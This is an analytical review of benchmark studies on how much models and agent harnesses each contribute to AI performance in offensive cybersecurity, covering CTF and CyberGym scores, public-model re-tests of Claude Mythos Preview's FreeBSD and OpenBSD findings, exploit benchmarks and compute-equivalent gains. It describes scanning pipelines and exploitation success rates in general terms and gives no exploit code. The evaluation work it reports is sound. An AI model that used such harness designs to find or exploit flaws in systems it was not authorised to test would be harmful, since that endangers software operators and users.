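The strongest evidence that the model matters more comes from NYU CTF Bench, the public set of university-level challenges that *CTFusion* compared with live contests. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from seven providers on all 200 challenges, using an extended version of D-CIPHER, a harness in which several agents divide the work. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 118 challenges (59%) and Gemini 3 Pro solved 104 (52%). Wizwand's *Capture The Flag on NYU CTF Bench full 200-challenge* lists 54 solved by the third-placed model and 5 by the last.

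The best and worst models are therefore more than 56 points apart. The largest harness effect Merves and colleagues report is a 9.5-point gain from replacing an ordinary Ubuntu system with Kali Linux and more than 100 preinstalled security tools. Automatically written prompts and tips for each type of challenge often lowered scores once the agent had good tools. CTFAgent had gained a lot from an environment with such hints when it ran GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models may need them less. Using different models for planning and execution brought no meaningful benefit either. This fits Palisade's result, where the agent solved only two fewer tasks when GPT-4o replaced o1-preview as the planner.

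The sixfold difference between the model and harness ranges depends on which models and harnesses Merves and colleagues chose, so it doesn't show that models matter six times as much in general. They varied parts of one good harness, while their models ranged from cheap to very expensive. The two ranges would have been much closer if they had included InterCode's original loop among the harnesses or left out the weakest models. They also caution that scores partly reflect how well a model works with the harness's tools and programming interface. A model that solved 5 of 200 challenges may have had trouble with the tool format, as the unscored models did in the first InterCode tests.

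*CyberEvolver* (2026) calculates that the best result in the original NYU benchmark paper was GPT-4's 10 of 200 challenges. The rise from that 5% to 59% reflects both better models and better harnesses. The real maximum may also be slightly below 200, since *CyberEvolver* had to exclude eight challenges that would not start reliably.

### GPT-4.1 in four harnesses on CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, whereas CTFs are puzzles designed to be solved. The median codebase has almost 390,000 lines. In the main version of the test, the agent gets a short description of a known flaw and the source code from before the fix. It has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. The benchmark is large enough that differences of a few points are unlikely to be noise.

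Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in two general coding agents, OpenHands and Codex, and two agents built for CTFs, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent. They set limits so that each harness cost about $2 per task. All four harnesses had similar success rates. By their figures, GPT-4.1 in OpenHands succeeded on 141 of 1,507 tasks, or about 9%.

In these results, changing the model made a larger difference than changing the harness. In OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9%, while three models specialised in software engineering scored 2.0% or less.

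But none of the four harnesses was designed for this task, so they may have scored alike because they all lacked the same features. Some of the difference between models also comes from problems that a harness could fix. OpenAI's o4-mini solved only about 2.5% of the tasks, and it often stopped to request confirmation from a nonexistent user, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests of Codex. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, a difference almost as large as the range between models in OpenHands.

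With GPT-4.1, the four harnesses together solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the harnesses have complementary strengths. Their logs support this to some extent, because OpenHands chained commands together while the CTF harnesses wrote more scripts. But the combined result again counts four attempts at each task, while a single harness gets one. Without repeated runs in one harness, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from differences between the harnesses rather than extra attempts.

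### What depthfirst changed

The security company depthfirst built a harness specifically for CyberGym and reports a success rate of about 53% in *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*. The best earlier result was about 28%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic credited "more effective scaffolding" for part of the improvement over Wang and colleagues' scores.

depthfirst developed its agent on 50 tasks and gives the approximate success rate after each change:

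| Change | Success on the 50 tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | – |
| GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 8 |
| Explaining how the test runs and scores an input | 38% | 8 |
| Letting the agent edit and recompile the program to observe it | 41% | 3 |
| A separate agent that first traces how data moves through the program | 48% | 7 |
| Helper agents for small, well-defined jobs | 51% | 3 |

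So 8 of the 29 points came from changing the model, and the other 21 are still a large gain for GPT-5. One of the biggest improvements came from the simplest change, which was telling the agent how the test ran its inputs. The original instructions left this out, and when an input failed to crash the program, the agent tended to conclude that the test was broken and give up. With the explanation, it kept trying. Adding one sentence to Naptime's prompt had a similar effect on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

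The order of the changes matters here too, because harness components can interact with each other as well as with the model. Letting the agent recompile the program added only 3 points at first because the agent rarely used the option. Recompiling became much more useful once a separate agent had that job, so the 3 points understate its value in the finished system.

Each score on the 50 tasks would have a standard error of around 7 points if it came from a single run. A single run of 50 tasks can't produce odd percentages such as 41% and 51%, so depthfirst presumably averaged several runs, which would reduce the error somewhat. The smaller steps between scores could still easily be noise. The final 53% is much more reliable because it comes from about 1,320 other tasks that depthfirst had not used for development.

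Several differences make the jump from 28% to 53% a poor estimate of the harness gain:

- The models differ. There is no score for GPT-5 in the basic agent on the 1,320 tasks, and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the finished one.
- depthfirst left out about 130 tasks whose format was less consistent, which may have made its set slightly easier.
- Its agent could look inside the running program and submit up to 50 candidate inputs at once. In the standard setup, the agent submits one input at a time and sees only the program's output. depthfirst did check every final answer against the original, unmodified program.
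- depthfirst gives neither the number of attempts nor the cost per task, so its agent may have used a far larger budget than the $2 in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

depthfirst also sells a security system built on the same principles, and so has an interest in the conclusion that system design matters more than the model. It acknowledges in a footnote that its result is not directly comparable with those of more general agents.

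### A harness in place of a newer model?

Shortly after depthfirst's evaluation, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported a score of 50%. A custom harness around an existing model had therefore slightly outscored the next strong model on this one benchmark. This is evidence, though weaker than it may seem, that a harness can sometimes substitute for a better model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are a smaller and a larger model of the same generation, released about two months apart, so the 22 points between them are not the gain from a new generation. Anthropic's harness may also have improved between the two scores. Whatever made Claude Opus 4.5 better at CyberGym presumably helps with many other tasks, whereas depthfirst designed its agent around the details of this test. The comparison therefore shows little about whether GPT-5 had become as capable as Claude Opus 4.5 in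 general.

depthfirst argues that gains from models and harnesses are "additive rather than competing". The scores don't show this. A stronger model might work out for itself how the test runs its inputs, in which case explaining it would add nothing. Running Claude Opus 4.5 in depthfirst's agent would settle the question. If the gains simply added up, it should score far above 53%.

Later results on CyberGym make large harness gains more credible. Tencent (2026) reports that its security system solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0%) on the first attempt using GLM-5.1, an open model from Zhipu AI. Zhipu AI had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code. This comparison isolates the harness better than depthfirst's because both results use the same model. With so many tasks, the 15-point difference is not due to chance. The budgets may still differ, and each company ran its own test. LLM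 Stats classes all seven of the CyberGym results it lists, including the 68.7%, as self-reported.

*Ranked First on CyberGym*, from another security firm, TrendAI, reports 97% for a system that mainly uses Claude Opus 4.6, more than 12 points ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. *CyberGym Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 66.6% on its own. If both figures are right, a harness helped an older model overtake newer ones, which is more than depthfirst showed. However, TrendAI's system combines several models, so the harness doesn't account for all of the 30-point difference. The newer models also ran without TrendAI's system and might do just as well in it.

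Comparing a system with the wrong baseline can show a harness gain that doesn't exist. *CyberGym Benchmark* describes Microsoft's MDASH system as an ensemble of several models, yet it subtracts Claude Mythos Preview's 83.1% from the 88.45% that Microsoft reported for MDASH and calls the 5-point difference the clearest measurement of what a harness adds. That would be correct only if MDASH ran on Mythos Preview. If the models in the ensemble were weaker, the harness added more than 5 points.

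By 2026, depthfirst itself wanted to move beyond CyberGym Level 1, the version of the test that describes the flaw to the agent. Its *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* points out that nearly all published results use this version, while security teams also have to find unknown flaws. The task is much harder without the description. GPT-4.1 in OpenHands then reproduced the target flaw in only 3.5% of Wang and colleagues' tasks. A harness that is excellent for confirming described flaws may help little in finding unknown ones.

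### Do harnesses explain more than models?

*Just a Wrapper?*, a 2026 MIT FutureTech study by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion from Merves and colleagues on tasks outside security. It used public results for 18 frontier models on benchmarks of programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most models had run in at least two harnesses per benchmark, usually a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark. Claude Opus analyzed the data under the researchers' guidance.

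They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run:

logit(accuracy) = benchmark effect + b × log(price) + error

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve. The fitted equation accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding a separate effect for each harness improved the prediction more than adding one for each model instead.

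This depends heavily on the method. The equation holds price fixed, which removes part of a better model's advantage because better models usually cost more. The 18 models were also all at or near the frontier when they came out. Adding GPT-3.5 Turbo would increase the variation between models, just as adding a very bad harness would increase the variation between harnesses. Since most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark, a harness effect can also include effects of the benchmark itself, such as how much extra spending helps there.

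The same caution applies to the NYU result. The share of the variation that comes from models or harnesses depends on which ones the researcher chose to test, so it may not hold in another test.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that, in the strongest cases, switching to a specialised harness gave the same accuracy for about one hundredth of the price. They equate this to roughly two years of progress, because the price of a given level of performance has typically fallen about tenfold per year. This conversion compares costs at an accuracy that both harnesses can reach, so it doesn't mean that a two-year-old model in a better harness could solve the hardest tasks that current models solve. The hundredfold figure is also relative to a general-purpose baseline harness in which the model has to write Python code for every action.

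### How differently models respond to the same change

Gundlach and colleagues found that harness changes helped models fairly evenly about as often as they helped some and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, a harness that lets the model debug its own code improved all the models' scores. On GAIA, switching to a specialised research harness changed the models' ranking almost completely. The rank correlation was 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, so any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order. But Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks, in which the ranking stayed stable even though the scores were hard to predict.

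Starace's own GAIA experiment provides the best statistical test of an interaction between model and harness, because it has almost 6,000 runs, whereas Cybench has only a few dozen tasks. A statistical model that let each harness's effect differ between AI models fitted the data far better than one that did not (p < 0.0001). The easier questions alone would have suggested that stronger models hardly depend on their harness, because the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points.

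At the harder level, all three Claude models did clearly better with a harness that had separate planning, acting and rating roles than with the simple loop, once runs affected by a software defect were excluded. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview showed no clear difference. Whether the more complex harness helped therefore seemed to depend more on the model's developer than on its overall strength, although the two harnesses also had different tools.

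CORE-Bench, which tests the ability to reproduce scientific results, shows how differently models can respond to a change of harness. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, who include the benchmark's maintainers, corrected faulty tasks, removed shortcuts and ran three models in three harnesses each on the 39 tasks of the new version. Reasoning settings varied between some of the runs.

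| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex) |

Switching from CORE-Agent to OpenCode raised GPT-5.4's score by 33 points, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 18 and left Claude Opus 4.5's unchanged, so the effect of the switch depended on the model. GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode, but this probably explains little of its gain, because the same increase added less than 3 points in Codex.

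Claude Code's advantage over CORE-Agent for Claude Opus 4.5 also shrank, from 36 points on the original benchmark to about 8 on the corrected version. The tasks and settings are not identical, so the reason is uncertain, but benchmark errors may affect one harness more than another. If so, correcting the tasks could erase some apparent harness gains.

Nadgir and colleagues also looked at why the scores differ. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the same in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 tried to read the answer off an image of a graph in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of its Codex runs. In Codex, it mostly got the original code to work and used its output. Reading a graph was often a last resort after the code had failed, and in those cases it succeeded only about half the time. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and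 harness are "not cleanly separable", because the harness limits the available approaches and the model determines how well it carries them out.

Gundlach and colleagues recommend running a model in several harnesses and taking the best result to estimate the most it can do. This matters especially for older models, because a harness tuned for the newest model may work poorly with them, as Claude Opus 4.1's lower score in Claude Code suggests. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to overestimate what the model can do, particularly with only 30 or 40 tasks, unless the tester picks the harness on separate tasks.

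## Public models on the vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected partners would get access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two security companies, AISLE and Vidoc Security, soon replied that public models could recognise some of the flaws it had found. Their tests resemble re-runs, except that the tasks were based on flaws a newer model had already found. If the public models could have found those flaws themselves in a good harness, the case for restricting Mythos Preview would be much weaker.

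### The two flaws at the centre of the dispute

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report that Anthropic's model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Two of these flaws became the main test of that claim. A 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD let an attacker take complete control of certain file servers. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely. Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward and the OpenBSD flaw quite subtle.

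The harness ran Claude Code on an isolated machine with the project's source code and a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then examined one file each, starting with the highest-rated, and could run the program to test for suspected flaws. A final agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

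The FreeBSD search covered hundreds of files in several hours, with no human help after the first request. The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. It produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

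More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and therefore secret, so outsiders could examine only a few cases. Anthropic also sells access to its models, so it benefits from a reputation for exceptional ability.

### Recognising a flaw in a short extract

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the company's founder, gave eight smaller and cheaper models only the FreeBSD function that contains the flaw. Fort explained in the prompt that the function handles login data from the network and that the sender controls one of the lengths, then called each model once, without tools. All eight reported the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

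The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b worked it out in full, Kimi K2 worked out most of it, and the other six failed. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, described the OpenBSD code as robust. The LessWrong essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the prompt also named the arithmetic problem behind the flaw, so even the successful models had a strong hint.

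A model can also score well on such a test by calling everything vulnerable. After a reader found that one of the models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's corrected code, Fort ran six models three times each on both the old and corrected versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run. Three models reported a flaw in the corrected code every time, so their success on the old code is almost no evidence of their ability.

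Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous search. Fort also asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible outlines, but none built or tested an exploit.

### A whole file in a coding agent

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* gave models more code and better tools. It tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opencode, an open-source coding agent, on flaws in five projects, with three runs per case. Staff chose the file that contained the flaw. The model then planned how to divide the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk. Vidoc prompted each agent for "concrete, evidence-backed vulnerabilities" and let it read any other file in the project. For FreeBSD, the plan had 42 chunks, one of which was the vulnerable function.

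| Project | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Botan (cryptography) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| FFmpeg (video) | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL (cryptography) | partial | partial |

"Partial" means the runs produced useful leads but did not identify the flaw. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model flagged a missing check in the right place but described its consequences incorrectly.

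Three runs leave a lot of uncertainty, because a model that finds a flaw in half of its attempts has a one in eight chance of finding it three times out of three. Vidoc Security also gives no count of false alarms, which is a more serious gap, since the correct report on FreeBSD could have come with two wrong ones or forty. The company attempted no exploits. Like AISLE, it has something to sell, and its article ends by arguing that security teams need a product such as its own to make use of these models.

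Neither study claims that small models can replace Mythos Preview. The Decoder covered both under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which goes well beyond their evidence. The security expert Bruce Schneier cited AISLE's study when he called Mythos Preview marketing hype. According to the LessWrong essay, he apparently advises AISLE.

### What choosing the code gives away

The main objection to both studies is that they relied on hindsight. Giving a model the right function or file does much of the search for it, using knowledge from Mythos Preview's discovery. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 files, and before the discovery nobody knew which one deserved attention. Vidoc Security reports that scanning a file cost less than $30. At $30 a file, scanning the whole kernel would cost about $1 million, while scanning the 500 most promising files would cost $15,000. Finding the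 bug this way is therefore affordable only if an earlier step ranks the right file near the top.

Testing in hindsight also disadvantages the older models in one way, because the test cases are all flaws that Mythos Preview found. The list excludes any flaw that Mythos Preview missed but an older model would have caught.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the results depend on which code a model is given. Semgrep, which sells code scanning software, ran five models eight times each with a simple prompt to find the vulnerability, first on the whole file and then on the vulnerable function alone. The table shows how many of the eight runs had all or part of the flaw as their main finding.

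| Code given to the model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, whole file | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FreeBSD, function only | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| OpenBSD, whole file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenBSD, function only | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Narrowing the code from a file to a function made a very large difference, even though the file was already the right one. Under Semgrep's strict grading, only one of these runs, by Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD function, described every part of the flaw.

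Opus 4.6 failed on the whole OpenBSD file in all eight of Semgrep's runs but succeeded in all three of Vidoc Security's. If its true success rate had been the same in both tests, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Stricter grading cannot explain the difference, because in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs Opus 4.6 named a function other than the vulnerable one as its main finding. The most likely cause is the harness. In Vidoc Security's test, the model chose chunks of the file and each agent concentrated on one, which made the task similar to Semgrep's function-only test. This is good evidence that a harness can narrow the search within a file, but it doesn't show whether a harness can find the right file.

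### Can the harness choose the code itself?

Fort answers the objection by arguing that any good harness narrows the search before the detailed analysis begins. Anthropic's did so by ranking files. *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a scanner Fort built to test the idea with cheap models. It examines every file. One model call writes a short security briefing on the file, a second looks for flaws, and several rounds of review filter the results. The reviewing model can search the rest of the code but cannot run anything.

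Fort ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. With help from coding assistants, Fort examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated most highly and reported several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's developers have confirmed. All of the work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the comparisons between models, cost less than $100. Because the bugs were new, Fort could not have used hindsight to steer the scanner towards them. Cheap models can therefore find some flaws in a very large codebase without being told where to look.

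It is less clear whether they would have found the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Fort tested the FreeBSD flaw separately, on only the file that contains it. Six models found it in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the corrected file. The harness is probably a large part of the reason for the low false-alarm rate, because GPT-OSS-20b had raised a false alarm in all three runs on the corrected function and raised none in this test. But the test counted only false reports of this flaw. In a scan of the whole kernel, the flaw would also have had to rank among the 30 to 40 findings that Fort reviewed, out of hundreds. Fort does not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

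In an outside test, *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner with two open models on the roughly 50 files of the FreeBSD subsystem that contains the flaw. Both models missed it at first. The first returned 30 findings and the second 21, nearly all of them false alarms. Judging by that run alone would have badly understated both models, because in repeat runs on the vulnerable file, the first reported the flaw 17 times out of 17, and the second's correct finding survived review in 11 of 14 tries.

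clearbluejar, who sells a course on such methods, then added a stage that asks whether an attacker could actually reach each suspected flaw. It cut the 30 findings to 5 and the 21 to 4, and it kept the real flaw when clearbluejar fed it in. The models were unchanged, so this is a real harness gain. But clearbluejar designed the filter after the flaw was public and knew which finding it had to keep.

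A better test would fix the harness before anyone knew where the flaws were. Researchers would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same complete codebases and the same spending limit, and reviewers would check the findings without knowing which model had produced them. They would then compare the number of real flaws, their severity and the number of false alarms. Running both models in both Anthropic's harness and AISLE's would also show how much the model and the harness each contribute. The codebases would need many flaws, because one famous discovery is weak evidence of a success rate. Carlini and colleagues do not report how often Mythos Preview finds the OpenBSD flaw when it examines the right file, so there is no rate to compare with Opus 4.6's three out of three.

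Nobody has published such a test. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* comes closest, since it has models search whole codebases and counts both missed flaws and false alarms. It tested for one type of access-control flaw in web software, and Mythos ranked 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws found. However, Mythos ran in Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many types of flaw, and Semgrep graded its answers differently, so the ranking could be due to the harness or the grading as easily as the model.

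### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on exploitation, which AISLE and Vidoc Security hardly tested. Once a model has recognised a mistake in the code, it still has to turn that mistake into something useful to an attacker, often despite several layers of protection. An outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance.

Carlini and colleagues compared the models on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Results on two later benchmarks from outside researchers, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, confirm the pattern. ExploitBench is a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, reports the results on both benchmarks. In each row of the table, both models used the same harness. The figures for partial successes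 on Firefox come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, working exploits in 250 attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Firefox, at least partial success in 250 attempts | 38 | 210 |
| ExploitGym, exploits of the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, attacker's code runs, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 depends on what counts as success. It produced working Firefox exploits about 90 times as often, but achieved at least partial success only 5.5 times as often, because Opus 4.6 frequently got partway without finishing.

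All of these tests start from a known flaw, so they measure exploitation rather than discovery. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* adds that the Firefox test removes some of the browser's protections and that nobody outside Anthropic has replicated it. A different harness might also have helped the older models. On ExploitBench, the only other model to run an attacker's code did so only in a proprietary harness, and on two flaws compared with Mythos Preview's 21.

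Anthropic's best comparison of how well the models find vulnerabilities uses about 1,000 open-source projects. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program takes in data, and Anthropic graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level and about 100 at the next, while Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two levels together. That is two to four times as many, depending on whether Opus 4.6's lowest-level count already includes the crashes at the next level. Only Mythos Preview reached the top level, where an attacker controls the program completely, and it did so ten times.

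Giving each model the same number of runs does not equalize spending. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, notes that Anthropic planned to charge five times as much for Mythos Preview as for an Opus model. If the runs were of similar length, five Opus 4.6 runs would have cost as much as one Mythos Preview run. The extra runs might have closed much of the gap in simple crashes, but probably not the gap at the top level.

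Ziegler works for XBOW, which sells automated security tests of websites and had early access to Mythos Preview from Anthropic. On XBOW's own benchmark, with the same harness for both models, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models could also read the source code. But when Ziegler adjusted for estimated cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best model on the benchmark.

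### Seven months ahead of trend

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). AISI likewise called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving quickly.

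The index mostly measures exploitation. It also combines results from different harnesses, so the full 7 months cannot be attributed to the model's weights. Epoch AI thinks some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI is less certain about discovery, where the best models had nearly solved every public benchmark it found. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. According to the LessWrong essay, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April and attributed 271 of them to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as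 much on running them. Ability and spending both rose before discoveries did, so it is unclear from the increase which mattered more.

Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Later figures support the first advantage better than the second. Help Net Security reports that outside firms confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 findings they reviewed, or 91%, although Anthropic probably did not choose those 1,900 at random from its 23,019 candidates. Carlini and colleagues had earlier reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. However, among the first 27 flaws to receive official identifiers, the model overrated the severity of 13 and underrated one.

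### What the scans of curl found

curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, was an unusually hard target. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, recounts that AI tools from AISLE and other companies had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding months. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, never got direct access to Mythos Preview. Someone else ran the scan on about 178,000 lines of code and sent a report.

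The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts the other four as false alarms. The report's descriptions of about twenty other bugs contained hardly any mistakes. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier tools and called the excitement about it mainly marketing. But he stressed that all modern AI tools find far more flaws than traditional tools do.

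The order of the scans partly explains Mythos Preview's low count. Earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs, so the count does not show that it would have found fewer than they did in the original code. AISLE's later result is more impressive for the same reason. It scanned the code again after curl's developers had dealt with the Mythos report and found six more vulnerabilities that received official identifiers.

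Mythos Preview had missed those six, unless some of them entered the code after its scan. But AISLE had been working on curl since 2025 and counts the project among its users. AISLE's commercial system is also far more elaborate than the single calls in Fort's first study, so the result is evidence for a harness that specialists have refined over many months, and only weak evidence of what a small model can do without one. Running both systems on the same earlier version of curl, with the same budget, would show how many flaws each finds that the other misses.

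## Expressing a harness gain as a multiple of training compute

Palisade's harness raised the number of tasks solved on InterCode-CTF by 45, and Tencent's raised the score on CyberGym by 15 percentage points. These gains are hard to compare because the tests are so different. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They studied ways to improve a model after its main training, including harnesses, prompts, tools and fine-tuning. An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount.

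Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Davidson and colleagues chose it as their unit because earlier research found that it predicts general ability well. Percentage points are a poorer unit, since five points can be a small improvement on one benchmark and a large one on another.

### Four steps to C′/C

The definition has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model with training compute C, without the enhancement.
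2. Measure the score p* of a model with the same training compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to score p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means the enhancement helped as much on that benchmark as five times the training compute would have. The definition assumes that developers balance model size and training data to reach each score with as little compute as possible. If the larger models had too little data, they would score lower than their compute allows, and the result would overstate the enhancement's value.

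Step 3 is the hardest, because nobody trains a new model just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on results in other papers, usually looking for cases where a smaller model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. In one study of mathematical word problems, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion when a verifier picked the best of the smaller model's 100 answers. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Many of their figures are lower bounds of this kind.

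A lower bound from one benchmark can still be higher than the typical benefit. Davidson and colleagues kept the highest estimate when they had several for the same benchmark, and they warn that researchers may choose benchmarks that make their methods look better.

Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. These are four of their estimates:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
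|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which trains a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | above 20 on facts and arithmetic | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought, which prompts for step-by-step reasoning | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | above 26 on word problems | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, an agent harness | above 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |

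LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) tries several possible next steps, tests the resulting code and continues from the most promising attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Public estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so by this measure LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS explored five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each option, so running it took up to 80 times as much compute as a single call.

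The estimates were sensitive to the choice of models. The figure of 9 for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, some of which had too little training data for their size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with another model family, they got only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05.

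### A formula for the multiplier

With results for at least three model sizes, Davidson and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to the scores without the enhancement and reading off C′. This is easy if the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Suppose that in the old harness they rise by b for each tenfold increase in compute, and that the new harness adds d. Extra compute has the same effect as the new harness when

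b × log₁₀(C′/C) = d

so

C′/C = 10^(d/b)

A hypothetical model solves 30% of tasks in the old harness and 50% in the new one. Its log-odds rise from −0.847 to 0, so d is 0.847. If b is 1, the multiplier is 10^0.847, or about 7. If b is 0.5, the multiplier is 10^1.694, or about 49. Halving b squares the multiplier, even though the harness and both scores are unchanged. A high multiplier can therefore mean that the new harness is very good or that extra training compute barely improves performance on this kind of task.

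The multiplier depends on the starting score too. A rise from 5% to 25% is also 20 percentage points, but it adds 1.846 to the log-odds and gives a multiplier of about 70 if b is 1.

The conversion also greatly magnifies sampling error. If the scores of 30% and 50% each came from 100 independent attempts, the 95% interval for d would run from about 0.27 to 1.43. Even if b were known to be exactly 1, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 2 to 27.

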